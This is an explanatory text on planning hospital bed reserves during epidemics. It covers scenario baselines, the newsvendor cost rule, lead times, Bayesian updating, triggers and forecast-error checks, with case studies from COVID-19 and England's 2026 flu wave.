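British Columbia made a plan much like this for the winter of 2020/21. In February 2020 the Canadian province had only foreign outbreaks to go by, and it compared its response with epidemics like those in Hubei, South Korea and northern Italy. By September it had its own data. The British Columbia Ministry of Health's *Management of COVID-19* (2020) took the province's own experience and current case rates as its reference and described four levels of demand:

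| Scenario | Intensive care patients | Other hospital patients |
|---|---|---|
| Low, as in June | 25 | 57 |
| Moderate | 55 | 98 |
| High, as at the spring peak | 108 | 201 |
| High++, twice the spring's cases | 214 | 400 |

On 1 September the province had 10 Covid-19 patients in intensive care and 20 in other beds, so it was in the Low scenario. The ministry kept High++ only as a stress test for contingency planning. It planned to use 19 hospitals first and the others only in an extreme situation. Each region would respond in stages, instead of the whole province emptying beds at once as it had in March. Every week officials would track the reproduction number, new cases per 100,000 people, the age of new cases and the number of occupied isolation beds.

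The ministry did not rely on every favourable trend. It expected distancing and vaccination to reduce influenza, but still assumed a full flu season when it calculated bed demand. The share of cases needing hospital care had fallen over the summer, as the virus spread mainly among younger people, but the ministry based its bed numbers on the spring share. That was prudent, because the share had begun to rise again by the end of August.

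Ontario Health's *Quick Reference Goals and Recommendations for Each COVID-19 Transmission Scenario* (2020) also includes instructions both to resume or accelerate scheduled care and to keep surge plans ready.

### The Strathclyde team's local plan

Some Scottish hospitals chose a favourable baseline earlier, against national advice. In March 2020 the Scottish Government told local health organisations to prepare for a reasonable worst case of four to five times their usual critical care demand, peaking in mid-May. One of these organisations, which ran three hospitals for about 650,000 people, worked with modellers at the University of Strathclyde. The modellers, Irvine and colleagues, used Italian data instead of the national assumptions.

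The team optimistically assumed that new cases would soon start to fall, as they had in Italy two and a half weeks after a similar lockdown. It was more cautious about local risks. For example, it counted more people as high-risk because high blood pressure was common in the area. It also checked its predictions against the hospitals' data and revised them almost daily.

The team predicted that critical care would peak in early April and stay at that level for two to three weeks. Its critical care predictions were accurate until about week eight. National planners kept using the original figures until late April, although demand had been below them since late March.

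The team was too optimistic about general wards, which emptied more slowly than it had predicted. The model left out infections caught in hospital. Patients also stayed longer than managers expected, because hospitals could no longer discharge them early to care homes. The Italian data supported a fast decline in new infections, but the team had no comparable evidence that the wards would empty as quickly.

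Irvine and colleagues conclude that following the national advice would have been expensive and futile, but they were assessing their own model, in one area, after a lockdown that worked. In France, too, favourable scenarios came closest to what happened, but planners in March 2020 could not have known that. The Scottish plan was defensible at the time because the team had evidence for its main assumption and checked it constantly.

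### A rule for weighing missing and idle beds

Inventory theory has a rule for deciding how much to prepare when demand is uncertain. It is known as the newsvendor rule, after a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing how many people will buy one. Let *C*ᵤ be the cost of one missing bed and *C*ₒ the cost of one idle bed. Another bed is worth preparing if the chance that a patient will need it, multiplied by *C*ᵤ, is greater than the chance that it will stand idle, multiplied by *C*ₒ. Planners should therefore add beds until the probability of having enough reaches

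*C*ᵤ / (*C*ᵤ + *C*ₒ).

If a missing bed is as bad as an idle one, the rule requires a 50 per cent chance of having enough beds, so the invented region should prepare 160. If a missing bed is three times as bad, the required chance is 75 per cent. Planning for the optimistic scenario alone does not reach that, so the region needs 256 beds, which give it an 85 per cent chance of having enough. If a missing bed is nine times as bad, the required chance is 90 per cent, and the region needs 423 beds.

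The average costs lead to the same choices. In this table, one idle bed costs 1:

| Beds prepared | Equal costs | Missing bed costs 3 | Missing bed costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 73 | 219 | 657 |
| 256 | 73 | 123 | 273 |
| 423 | 190 | 190 | 190 |

If a missing bed is exactly as bad as an idle one, 160 and 256 beds do equally well, and the rule gives the lower number. If a missing bed is worse, but less than about 5.7 times as bad, the rule gives 256. Managers therefore don't have to agree on an exact ratio. They can ask whether a missing bed is more than about six times as bad as an idle one, which they might be able to settle in a meeting.

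The choice is also sensitive to the probabilities. If the experts lowered the probability of the pessimistic scenario from 15 to 9 per cent and raised that of the middle one by the same amount, the nine-to-one ratio would lead to 256 beds instead of 423. New data can easily change a probability by that much within days.

### Why the costs are hard to state

Hospitals have used this rule for decisions with simpler costs. *A discrete event simulation approach for reserving capacity for emergency patients* applies it in a radiology department to decide how many scanning slots to keep free for emergencies. The department's managers preferred paying for overtime to leaving machines idle, so the model treats an idle slot as twice as costly as an overtime slot. With those costs, the reserved slots are enough on only about one day in three. This is acceptable if staff can do the remaining scans in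 the evening, but a patient who needs a ventilator cannot wait.

Money is a poor common unit for comparing patients. *Data-Driven Models for Capacity Allocation of Inpatient Beds* uses the newsvendor rule to divide a Chinese public hospital's beds between urgent and regular patients. The hospital's payment system made the real income from each patient too complicated to model, so the model instead uses a measure of the two groups' relative priority, which still requires someone to decide how much more an urgent patient counts than a regular one.

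For intensive care, planners can start with deaths. *COVID-19 scenario modelling for the mitigation of capacity-dependent deaths in intensive care* (Wood, McWilliams and colleagues, 2020) separates deaths that happen because no bed is free from those that happen even with a bed. Turning a patient away raises their risk of death by the difference between the risk without a bed and the risk with one. Suppose that in the invented region 50 per cent of intensive care patients die with a bed and 90 per cent die without one. Each patient turned away then adds 0.4 deaths. If patients stay ten days, being one bed short for 20 days means turning away two patients, which adds 0.8 deaths.

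Keeping beds empty can also do serious harm, because hospitals often free them by cancelling operations. In spring 2020, California prepared for a large surge with extra space in hospitals and separate care sites. The California Department of Public Health's *County Regional Surge Plan Guidance* reports that early restrictions changed the course of the epidemic and that excess hospitalisations peaked below 4,000. Hospitals had postponed other care to create the reserve. The harm from such delays is hard to count because it may appear months later and doctors may not connect it with the cancelled appointment.

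The harm and expense of keeping a bed idle also rise with the number of idle beds. A hospital can free the first few by reopening a closed ward or postponing minor surgery, but to free another hundred it may have to delay cancer operations. Planners who use one average for every bed will keep too few ready at first and too many later. They can avoid this by applying the rule to one group of beds at a time, starting with the least harmful and expensive to free.

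### How lead time changes the choice

The cost ratio matters less if planners can correct a mistake quickly. To be safe even in the pessimistic scenario, the invented region only has to open as many beds today as that scenario will require before the next decision can take effect, rather than all 423. How soon that decision can take effect depends on when planners next review the data and how long they then need to open beds.

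| Next review | Time to open beds | Next decision takes effect | Optimistic | Middle | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None within 21 days | – | Day 21 | 160 | 256 | 423 |
| After 7 days | 7 days | Day 14 | 160 | 207 | 273 |
| After 2 days | 3 days | Day 5 | 160 | 167 | 175 |

Epidemic patients already occupy 160 beds. Protecting against the pessimistic scenario therefore takes 263 extra beds with no review, 113 with a review after a week and 15 with a review after two days. With a two-day review, the three scenarios are so close that the choice of baseline hardly matters.

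At every review, planners repeat the calculation from the latest occupancy, without needing to know which scenario is under way. If admissions stay flat, they keep about 15 beds idle instead of 263. But if the pessimistic scenario occurs, they have to keep opening beds, at a rate that rises from about 6 a day after day 5 to 26 a day by day 21. A hospital therefore doesn't have a fast reserve if it can open 15 beds quickly but then runs out of staff.

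The cautiously optimistic baseline of 230 beds is safe only if the reserve opens quickly. In the pessimistic scenario, patients would fill those beds on day 11. If the reserve takes three days to open, planners have to act by day 8, when admissions would be about 34 a day in the pessimistic scenario and 26 in the middle one. If it takes a week, they have to act by day 4, when admissions would be about 26 and 23 a day. Daily admissions vary by about 5 in either direction by chance, so on day 4 planners could easily mistake one scenario for the other. If the reserve takes a week to open, they should therefore start with more than 230 beds.

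In *A Scalable Forecasting Framework to Predict COVID-19 Hospital Bed Occupancy*, Heins, Schoenfelder and colleagues describe forecasts for Bavaria that reached only one week ahead and came out every Monday and Thursday. Each had a low, a middle and a high scenario, with case numbers falling, staying constant or rising. Smaller hospitals set aside wards for Covid-19 only when the forecasts showed that the specialised wards in larger hospitals were nearly full. The University Hospital Augsburg, which had cancelled all but essential planned surgery in the first wave, slowly resumed other operations once the forecasts showed enough free beds.

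Denmark had to expand its reserve of hospital beds while already using it. *Denmark has enough hospital beds to handle COVID-19* (The Copenhagen Post, 15 December 2020) reported that the national health authority considered capacity sufficient. Three days later the authority, Sundhedsstyrelsen, described an agreement with the regions to open up to 885 ordinary and 300 intensive care beds for Covid-19 patients in stages. About 55 per cent of the ordinary beds and 26 per cent of the intensive care beds were already in use. Some regions were close to their planned maximum, so the authority asked all of them how they would add beds beyond it.

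By 28 December, Covid-19 patients occupied 759 ordinary beds, and at that rate of growth they would have filled all 885 around New Year (Sundhedsstyrelsen, 2020). But the authority had raised the limit to 1,330 on 23 December, and two regions brought it to 1,611 on the 31st (Sundhedsstyrelsen, 2021). Frequent reviews of the figures made it possible to respond in time. The response also relied on Danish regions postponing planned care on a large scale, which left fewer beds for other patients.

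The Danish figures also show why a reserve needs separate numbers for each kind of bed. The number of Covid-19 patients in ordinary beds was almost twice the spring peak of 389, but 113 were in intensive care, compared with 146 in the spring. Planners who had scaled up the spring figures in proportion would have prepared too many intensive care beds for the number of ordinary ones.

A region can reasonably use different baselines for different resources because lead times differ. The invented region can free ward beds within days, so it could use the cautiously optimistic baseline to plan this week's beds. Training intensive care nurses takes months, so it should use a worse scenario to decide how many to train.

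### The case against a favourable baseline

Critics of favourable baselines doubt that reserves open as quickly as planners assume, and the evidence on staff supports them. Litton and colleagues surveyed all 194 Australian intensive care units in August and September 2021. The units had 2,183 staffed beds and space for 3,440 more. The ventilator shortage of early 2020 had ended, and the units' 7,196 ventilators were more than enough for every bed. But nurses were still scarce, and at normal staffing levels the units could staff only 383 more beds. A planner who counted bed spaces would have thought the reserve was about nine times its actual size.

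Spanish hospitals expanded quickly in spring 2020. Nunez-Villaveiran, González-Castro and colleagues (2020), in *All for One and One for All*, surveyed intensive care units and found that bed capacity in the 67 that replied had grown by 160 per cent, with doctors from other specialties helping. The added beds may not be equivalent to ordinary intensive care beds. Litton and colleagues point to studies from the United States and Europe in which patients did significantly worse when intensive care units had to stretch their staff and treat people in unfamiliar places. Planners who include these beds in the reserve should therefore allow for some extra deaths.

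During Melbourne's second wave, moving patients to intensive care units with free beds was faster than opening and staffing new ones, Pilcher, Coatsworth and colleagues (2021) report in *A national system for monitoring intensive care unit demand and capacity*. Units in the state of Victoria admitted 237 patients with Covid-19 pneumonia between July and September 2020, most of them in the north-west of the city. Doctors could find free beds on a new national dashboard, which every unit updated twice a day. More than 500 ventilators were unused even on the busiest days, while at one point more than 60 critical care staff were unavailable for 15 days in a row because of infection or exposure. Transfers worked because demand was concentrated in a few hospitals, and they would help much less in an epidemic that filled hospitals across the city at once.

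The second objection is that people die when beds run out, and revising the plan later cannot reverse those deaths. Wood and colleagues modelled a large English hospital that normally had 45 intensive care beds. They estimated that expanding to 100 beds, shortening stays by a quarter and flattening the peak to 26 admissions a day would together prevent 75 per cent of the deaths caused by a lack of beds and reduce total deaths by 30 per cent. Because the estimate combines three measures, it does not show how many lives the extra beds alone would save. But it supports giving heavy weight to a shortage of intensive care beds, and so using a more pessimistic baseline for intensive care than for general wards.

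Optimism is also politically convenient because a favourable baseline lets a government delay restrictions, avoid cancelling operations and spend less, so officials may accept weak evidence for it. Pessimism can be convenient too, since people rarely blame a manager for beds that weren't needed, and patients with cancelled operations are less visible than patients in corridors. Planners can limit both temptations by recording the evidence for each favourable value and the name of the person authorised to open the reserve.

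Planners should also test the reserve before relying on it. The region could open one reserve ward on an ordinary weekday, with the nurses named in the plan, and measure how long it takes. If the plan allows three days and the ward takes seven, 230 beds are too few.

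## Revising the baseline as data arrive

New data arrive every day after planners choose a baseline. If they revise it each time, they will keep opening and closing wards, but they will open beds too late if they wait until they are certain. To avoid both problems, they need to know which data change first and how much of a change could be chance.

### Which data move first

People catch an infection, feel ill, get tested and, in some cases, go to hospital, so an epidemic appears in different statistics at different times. Nobody can count infections as they happen, so the earliest usable data usually come from tests and emergency departments.

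Scobie, Panaggio and colleagues (2023), in *Correlations and Timeliness of COVID-19 Surveillance Data Sources and Indicators*, measured the order for Covid-19 in the United States from April 2022 to March 2023. They shifted each series by up to 35 days in either direction and kept the shift at which it best matched hospital admissions:

| Indicator | Timing relative to admissions |
|---|---|
| Share of tests that are positive | 4 days earlier |
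| Share of emergency visits that are for Covid-19 | 4 days earlier |
| Reported cases | 1 day earlier |
| Share of all hospital beds with Covid-19 patients | 3 days later |
| Share of intensive care beds with Covid-19 patients | 4 days later |
| Deaths, from death certificates | 8 days later |
| Deaths, from the states' running totals | 21 days later |

Infection comes well before hospital admission. Dutch intensive care patients in their sixties had caught the virus an average of 11 days before they entered hospital, according to Klinkenberg, Backer and colleagues (2024), in *Projecting COVID-19 intensive care admissions for policy advice, the Netherlands*. They reached intensive care two days after admission and stayed there for 15 days on average.

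Early indicators show the direction of a change more reliably than its size. Up to March 2022, each hospital admission per 100,000 Americans corresponded to about half a percentage point of test positivity. Over the following year it corresponded to 1.0 to 1.4 points, depending on the data source, because people were testing less. A planner who kept using the old ratio would have expected two to three times as many admissions as occurred.

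In the invented region, admissions distinguish the three scenarios sooner than occupancy does. After seven days, there are 20, 25 or 32 admissions a day, and patients occupy 160, 173 or 189 beds. Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* that the number of people in hospital follows from admissions and lengths of stay. A planner who revises the probabilities for high admissions, and then again for high occupancy, therefore counts the same patients twice. Comparing admissions with occupancy is still useful as a check on the length of stay.

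### Delays and corrections

Reporting delays shorten the warning an early indicator gives. Mellor and colleagues give the example of an indicator that runs two weeks ahead of admissions but takes a week to reach analysts, which leaves one week of warning. The shifts that Scobie and colleagues found come from completed data, so planners working in real time also have to account for the reporting delay.

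These delays can be longer than the lead. In Chicago, officials matched hospital records to confirmed cases once a week and could analyse the result two days later, so a dataset released on a Friday ended with the previous Sunday's admissions. In Brazil, severe respiratory illnesses appeared in the national system a median of 11 days after the patient's first symptoms, according to *Joint Bayesian Nowcasting of Severe Acute Respiratory Illness and COVID‐19 Positives*.

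Hospitals also correct old figures. *Tracking changes in SARS-CoV-2 transmission with a novel outpatient sentinel surveillance system* found that three months after its study period in Chicago ended, the records included 6,294 Covid-19 hospitalisations from that period that had previously been missing.

Missing reports can make a growing epidemic appear to shrink. Suppose that hospitals in the invented region have so far reported only 60 per cent of admissions for day 7, the latest day. In the pessimistic scenario, 32 patients were admitted that day, but the chart shows 19, one fewer than on the first day. Planners can leave the most recent days off the chart, but they will then notice changes later. Alternatively, they can estimate the missing reports from past delays, a method called nowcasting. Here they would divide 19 by 0.6 to get about 32. The estimate adds uncertainty because the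 share reported so far varies from day to day.

### One update in the invented region

The region's experts gave the optimistic, middle and pessimistic scenarios probabilities of 50, 35 and 15 per cent. A week later, hospitals have admitted 175 epidemic patients. The scenarios predicted about 140, 157 and 178.

To revise the probabilities, planners multiply each one by the chance of seeing 175 admissions if that scenario were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100 per cent. This is Bayes' rule. If patients arrive independently of one another, the number of arrivals follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of *n* admissions when a scenario predicts *λ* is

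e^(−*λ*) *λ*^*n* / *n*!.

Updating the experts' weights requires only the relative likelihood of the count in each scenario. A count of 175 is about 22 times as likely in the middle scenario as in the optimistic one, and about 56 times as likely in the pessimistic scenario as in the optimistic one. Multiplying the weights by these ratios gives 50 × 1 for the optimistic scenario, 35 × 22 for the middle and 15 × 56 for the pessimistic, which rescale to about 3, 47 and 50 per cent. After one week of data, the weight on the optimistic scenario, which the experts thought most likely, has fallen from 50 to about 3 per cent.

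Patients do not arrive independently, so that conclusion is too strong. An outbreak in one care home can send ten residents to hospital in two days. Patient numbers on the Vancouver wards had about four times the variance that chance alone would give, though the waves caused part of the excess.

If planners allow for four times the variance, they can take the fourth root of each relative likelihood. The 22 becomes 2.2 and the 56 becomes 2.7:

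| | Optimistic | Middle | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected admissions in the first week | 140 | 157 | 178 |
| Probability before the data | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| After 175 admissions, independent arrivals | 3% | 47% | 50% |
| After 175 admissions, four times the variance | 30% | 46% | 24% |

The two results lead to different decisions. If a missing bed is three times as bad as an idle one, planners need a 75 per cent chance of having enough beds. Under the first result, 256 beds give them only a 50 per cent chance, so they need 423. Under the second, 256 beds give them a 76 per cent chance, so they can keep that number. The difference of 167 beds depends entirely on how much random variation the planners allow for.

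Suppose the region overreacts by freeing all 423 beds and then admits 200 patients in the second week. The middle scenario predicted 198 and the pessimistic one 283, so with either variance the rule now gives 256 beds. The region has postponed operations to free 167 beds that it no longer plans to use. If the planners then announce a third figure in three weeks, ward managers may stop acting on them.

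The case for 256 is also weak. With 176 admissions instead of 175, the calculation with the larger variance would also have favored 423. And in the pessimistic scenario, patients fill 256 beds on day 13, before the second week's count is complete. Planners who stay at 256 should therefore prepare the reserve and review the decision on day 10. Expected admissions over the three days to day 10 are 60, 79 and 105 under the different scenarios, so even this short count will help to tell them apart.

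Planners can estimate the variance from their own records. For each past week, they square the difference between actual admissions and the trend, divide by the trend, and then average the results across weeks. If the average is close to 1, arrivals are roughly independent, but if it is close to 4, the more cautious update is appropriate. At the start of an epidemic there are too few weeks of data for this estimate, and assuming independence is riskier than using the more cautious update.

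### The Dutch weekly procedure

The Dutch public health institute revised its three-week projections of intensive care admissions every week and presented them to the government's medical advisers. Another Dutch body, which planned hospital capacity and moved patients between hospitals, projected admissions by assuming that their current growth rate would continue. This method could not account for a restriction introduced a few days earlier, because it had not yet affected admissions.

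Klinkenberg and colleagues describe the procedure as it ran from 28 March 2020 to 6 January 2021. It had a fixed order:

1. Re-estimate what happens to infected people from the latest data, including the chance of hospital and intensive care admission by age, the delays between stages and the lengths of stay.
2. Estimate how much people of different ages meet under the current restrictions. Two researchers separately judged how each set of measures would change contacts at home, school, work and elsewhere, then agreed on a range.
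3. Adjust the rate of transmission until the model reproduces the daily intensive care admissions so far.

The modellers then ran 200 simulations with different values. They allowed for more uncertainty in the most recent two weeks because few people infected in that time had reached intensive care yet, so the modellers could not use admissions to confirm their judgement about contacts.

The last step limited overreaction. The modellers let the transmission rate change only on dates when policy had changed, apart from two dates in March 2020 that they estimated from the data. They accepted an extra change only if it improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity. By January 2021 they had needed six changes, and only two of the corrections were large. However, they treated intensive care admissions as independent arrivals, and they tried a distribution with more variance but did not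 adopt it.

Actual admissions fell within the 95 per cent prediction interval for most of the three-week projections. The projections were too high in late March 2020, when people cut their contacts by more than the rules required, and at times in August, when numbers were low. Some were too low in November, possibly because people were following the rules less closely or because the virus spread more easily in colder weather. After the modellers added a seasonal effect in January 2021, the November correction became much smaller.

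The projections improved soon after each error, as data on new admissions arrived. But hospitals had to rely on inaccurate projections in the weeks before each correction, and both large corrections came when the epidemic was changing pace, which is when hospitals most needed accurate numbers. Even careful weekly updates therefore don't replace reserve capacity.

### From borrowed data to local data in Freiburg

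At the start of an epidemic, a hospital has too few patients of its own to revise its baseline. The University Medical Center Freiburg, a German hospital with 1,600 beds near the French border, began with data from elsewhere. *Navigating hospitals safely through the COVID-19 epidemic tide* (Donker, Bürkin and colleagues, 2020) compares the case curves of Germany, Italy, Lombardy and the Italian province of Lodi. Germany was ten days behind Italy, which was 21 days behind Lodi. Growth in Lodi had slowed by 7 March 2020, so Donker and colleagues expected the German peak 31 days later, on 7 April, and assumed that cases would then fall as fast as they had risen. Four of the hospital's specialists estimated how many patients would need intensive care and how long patients would stay.

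By 5 April the hospital had admitted 153 Covid-19 patients, so the modellers could replace the specialists' estimates with the hospital's records and run the model daily on local cases.

| | Peak ward beds | Peak intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from other regions' data | 116 on 9 April | 47 on 19 April |
| First forecast from local data, 5 April | 102 on 17 April | 49 on 25 April |
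| Actual | 66 on 8 April | 34 on 8 April |

The first local forecast was hardly better than the borrowed one. It was closer for the wards but slightly worse for intensive care. It also predicted later peaks for both than the borrowed forecast had, though they came only three days after it was made. Restrictions had begun on 20 March, but earlier growth still influenced the fitted trend. Some local data were also very sparse. The model estimated that patients leaving intensive care stayed on the wards for an average of 40.5 days, based on four discharges. The forecasts matched actual occupancy by 14 April, after the peak had passed.

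The borrowed forecast was too high by 50 ward beds and 13 intensive care beds, but it gave the hospital three weeks to cancel operations, move staff and find equipment. If managers had waited for their own data, they would have had three days. They even treated the forecast as the minimum to prepare for, given what was happening in Lombardy and Alsace. Donker and colleagues consider the overestimate an acceptable safety margin, but they do not account for any harm to patients whose treatment the hospital postponed.

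A hospital could combine the two sources for a while, giving its own records more weight as the number of completed stays grows. It should also check whether its data come mostly from before or after the latest restrictions, because data from a hundred patients infected before a lockdown give a good estimate of length of stay but a poor one of next week's admissions.

### Changing a number, the baseline or the scenarios

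Planners often use the word "update" for three different changes, and a hospital manager needs to know which one they have made.

The smallest revision is to change a number that all the scenarios share, such as the mean length of stay. A shorter mean stay lowers the region's middle scenario from 256 beds to 230, although the planners still expect the same epidemic. They can make such changes as often as the data allow.

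Changing the baseline means committing beds for a different scenario, for example moving from 256 beds to 423. The scenarios stay the same, but planners now judge their probabilities or the costs differently. Because wards and operating lists also have to change, planners should change the baseline at a fixed review or when a trigger is reached.

Planners have to replace the scenarios when none of them fits the data any longer. Bayes' rule cannot reveal this, because the probabilities it assigns to the existing scenarios always add up to 100 per cent. If the region had admitted 250 patients in the first week, the update with the larger variance would have given the pessimistic scenario a probability of 83 per cent, even though that scenario predicted only 178 admissions. Planners therefore need a separate check on whether the data are plausible under any scenario. With four times the Poisson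 variance, a week's count in the pessimistic scenario should rarely exceed 231, so a count of 250 is a reason to write new scenarios.

Reweighting South Africa's scenarios could not have corrected them, because both assumed that more than 80 per cent of the population would catch the virus. The national model of May 2020 projected 8.01 million confirmed cases by 1 October in the optimistic scenario and 8.62 million in the pessimistic one, with between 72,281 and 77,899 hospital beds in use at the peak. *The role of modelling and analytics in South African COVID-19 planning* concludes that the scenarios underestimated how strict the restrictions would be and how well people would follow them. Towards the end of the second wave, the modellers added two-week forecasts, which they updated weekly for cases and three times a week for admissions.

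A baseline can also become obsolete between waves. *Control Centre for Intensive Care as a Tool for Effective Coordination* reports that Covid-19 patients in the Czech Republic occupied fewer than 100 intensive care beds in the spring of 2020, around 1,200 at the autumn and winter peaks, and 1,574 on 1 March 2021. Small corrections to the spring figure would not have prepared hospitals for this increase.

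### Triggers

A trigger is a measured value, fixed in advance, at which a planned action starts. It saves planners from arguing about the decision during the busiest week. They have to specify the measure, the value, who checks it and what happens next.

The value follows from the lead time. Suppose that the invented region keeps 256 beds as its baseline, needs three days to open its reserve and receives admissions data one day late. Patients fill 256 beds on day 13 in the pessimistic scenario, so the trigger has to be reached by day 9. A total of 200 admissions in seven days meets that condition:

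| | Optimistic | Middle | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions in the seven days to day 9 | 140 | 168 | 203 |
| Day on which the total passes 200 | Never | Day 15 | Day 9 |

Random variation can still set off the trigger. In the middle scenario, with four times the Poisson variance, the total would exceed 200 on day 9 about one time in nine. The total in that scenario also passes 200 on day 15, when 256 beds will be enough for almost another week. Planners should therefore recalculate the trigger at every review.

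The CDC used similar values in the United States, separating low, medium and high levels of Covid-19 at 10 and 20 weekly admissions per 100,000 people. In a region of one million, the upper value is 200 admissions a week. But the CDC designed these levels for monitoring the epidemic, and a hospital that takes longer to open its reserve capacity would need a lower value.

Hospitals had little evidence on triggers when they first needed them. In June 2020 Alberta Health Services found only two studies of thresholds, both about when to tighten or relax restrictions, and almost nothing on how reliable the thresholds were. Its advisers thought it made intuitive sense to use demand for intensive care instead of community cases, but no approach was clearly better. They recommended high thresholds only for health systems with the capacity to meet the extra demand, and thought local thresholds adapted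 better than provincial ones.

Hospitals can test a trigger on past waves, provided they use only the data that were available on each day. *Design of effective outpatient sentinel surveillance for COVID-19 decision-making* applied this limit in simulations comparing outpatient cases, hospital admissions and occupancy as triggers for restrictions. On each simulated day, the rule could use only data at least three days old.

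A single threshold can cause repeated switching. If the region's weekly total is 195, 205, 198 and 206 on successive days, a rule that opens the reserve above 200 and closes it below 200 would open it twice in four days. Planners can avoid this by setting a lower threshold for closing, such as 150. They can also require two high readings in a row before opening, although this delays opening by a day. Another option is to keep a ward open for at least two weeks once it is staffed.

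Planners should usually open beds based on admissions, which rise first, and close them based on occupancy, because many patients are still in bed when admissions fall.

Opening a reserve in stages is also safer. In the region, planners could open 60 beds when weekly admissions reach 200 and the rest when admissions reach 240. A false alarm would then affect fewer other patients, and the planners would have a few more days of data before freeing the remaining beds.

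### England's influenza wave of November and December 2026

In late November 2026 English hospitals had to decide whether influenza was early or severe. The previous winter had also begun early, and the warnings of a "superflu" had turned out to be exaggerated. These are the weekly admission rates that Christina Pagel, who analyses the official data, gave in her articles of 27 November and 3 December:

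| Week ending | Flu admissions per 100,000 people | Change in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2026 | 5 | |
| 22 November 2026 | 9.0 | up almost 80% |
| 29 November 2026 | 12.6 | up 40% |

On 27 November, with data to the 22nd, Pagel (2026) wrote in *Flu is high and early and Covid is back in England* that it was too soon to tell which of three courses flu would take. It could peak within a week or so, as it had the year before, or keep growing into a very bad season. It could also level off and then decline slowly, as in 2023/24, which would keep hospitals under pressure for longer. The rate of 9.0 was compatible with all three because it was still below the previous winter's peak of 10.5.

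One more week of data ruled out a repeat of the previous winter, because the rate of 12.6 was well above that winter's peak. The two worst recent seasons did not reach this level until mid-December 2022 and the week after Christmas 2024. In *Shaping up for a bad flu year in England* (2026), published on 3 December, Pagel concluded that the season was already worse than the last one, and she expected it to match the bad winter of 2024/25 even if it peaked the following week.

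The number of occupied beds made the difference from the previous year look larger than it was. Kirby and Jones reported that an average of 3,834 flu patients a day were in hospital in the week to 29 November, compared with 1,717 in the same week of 2025. That is more than double, but new admissions were only about one and a half times as high. Pagel explains that occupied beds add up admissions from roughly the past fortnight, so the number gets high sooner when the season starts earlier. The share of flu patients in critical care had barely changed, at 3.6 per cent (139 patients) compared with 4.0 per cent (69 patients), so planners had no reason to change the share they assumed.

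Hospitals may have had to change the kind of beds they planned for. A UKHSA epidemiologist said in The News International's report of 5 December that much of the increase came from influenza A(H1N1), which tends to affect children more severely. A hospital that used the previous winter's age mix to convert the forecast into beds could have too few on its children's wards.

Some figures were out of date when people read them. On the evening of 2 December, DHSC's *Flu hospitalisations almost double* (2026) reported that admissions had risen by nearly 80 per cent in the week to 22 November. Data released the next day showed a 40 per cent rise in the week to 29 November. On 4 December, *Flu surge* (Timson, 2026) still gave the earlier rate of nine per 100,000 as last week's. A planner who assumed another week of 80 per cent growth from 9.0 would have expected a rate of 16.2 for the week to 29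 November instead of 12.6.

The slower growth did not show that the peak was near. In the past five years of data, Pagel found no consistent pattern in how soon flu peaked after growth slowed. In 2025 it peaked the following week, but in other years it kept growing for three more weeks. The early indicators were also still rising. UKHSA's *National flu and COVID-19 surveillance report* (2026), published on 3 December, found that 23.8 per cent of flu tests were positive on 29 November, up from 17.9 per cent a week earlier. Visits to family doctors for flu-like illness had risen from 12.7 to 18.2 per 100,000 registered patients. UKHSA still rated flu activity as "moderate".

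The latest figure available on 5 December 2026 was nearly 4,300 flu patients in hospital at the end of November, a third more than the previous winter's peak of 3,215. Timson gives peaks of around 5,000 for the winters of 2022/23 and 2024/25, but hospitals should not treat 5,000 as the upper limit for this season. If the number of patients kept rising as fast as it did at the end of November, it would have passed 5,000 in the first days of December, before new figures were published.

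A hospital that had used the winter of 2025/26 as its baseline therefore had good reason to drop it on 3 December. It could use the two bad winters as its new baseline and keep a reserve in case admissions grow for another three weeks. It should also allow for Covid-19 admissions, which were flat in the latest week but about three times as high as at the same point in either of the previous two winters.

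## Checking scenarios against what happened

Once a wave has passed, planners can compare the number of patients projected in each scenario with the number who came. If the two differ, the scenario's assumptions may not have come true, for example because the government closed schools that planners had assumed would stay open. Or the assumptions may have held, but the model still produced the wrong number. Planners have to separate these errors because the first calls for different assumptions next time and the second for a better model.

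### Warnings that prevent what they describe

A projection can also change the outcome. If it alarms ministers or the public, new restrictions and greater caution may reduce transmission, making the projection look too high. *Retrospective analysis of COVID-19 hospitalization modelling scenarios which guided policy response* (Starck and Langevin, 2023) quotes the epidemiologist Nina Fefferman as saying that in an ideal world "every epidemiological prediction of an outbreak would end up failing".

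None of the scenarios in a French modelling report of 26 October 2020 included a lockdown. Two days later, President Emmanuel Macron announced a national lockdown and called the report's worst case unavoidable, so the accuracy of the scenarios cannot be checked against later hospital admissions.

Modellers cannot attribute every overestimate to new restrictions. Restrictions take at least two weeks to affect hospital admissions, so an error in the first two weeks of a projection must have another cause, such as a wrong estimate of how many infected people need hospital. For later weeks, planners can rerun the model with the assumptions that came true, as Howerton and colleagues suggest for the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub.

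Suppose the invented region's government sees the pessimistic scenario, with its 423 occupied beds on day 21, and closes schools immediately. Infections stop growing that day, but admissions keep rising for two more weeks, then level off at about 50 a day. With these new admissions, the bed formula gives 349 beds on day 21, and hospitals count 344. The scenario was 79 beds too high. The school closure accounts for 74 of those beds, and model error for the other 5.

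To do this, planners have to know how much the closure reduced transmission. If they estimate that from the same admissions, the rerun will match the outcome even if the model is poor.

### Measuring the errors

The forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive error means that planners expected too many patients. Planners can calculate it for projections too. The mean error is the average of these differences, and it shows whether the projections were too high or too low overall. The mean absolute error ignores the plus and minus signs before averaging, so it shows how large a typical error was. These are the results for the invented region:

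| | Day 7 | Day 14 | Day 21 | Mean error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 160 | 160 | 160 | −110 | 110 |
| Middle | 173 | 207 | 256 | −58 | 58 |
| Pessimistic | 189 | 273 | 423 | +25 | 31 |
| Pessimistic, rerun with schools closed | 189 | 273 | 349 | 0 | 7 |
| Beds actually occupied | 199 | 268 | 344 | | |

The rerun has a mean error of zero although it was wrong on all three days, because an underestimate of 10 beds cancels two overestimates of 5. Planners therefore need both measures. Some evaluators also express errors as a percentage of the outcome, which can mislead when there are few patients. A hospital that expects four patients and gets two has made an error of 100 per cent, but it has only two beds too many.

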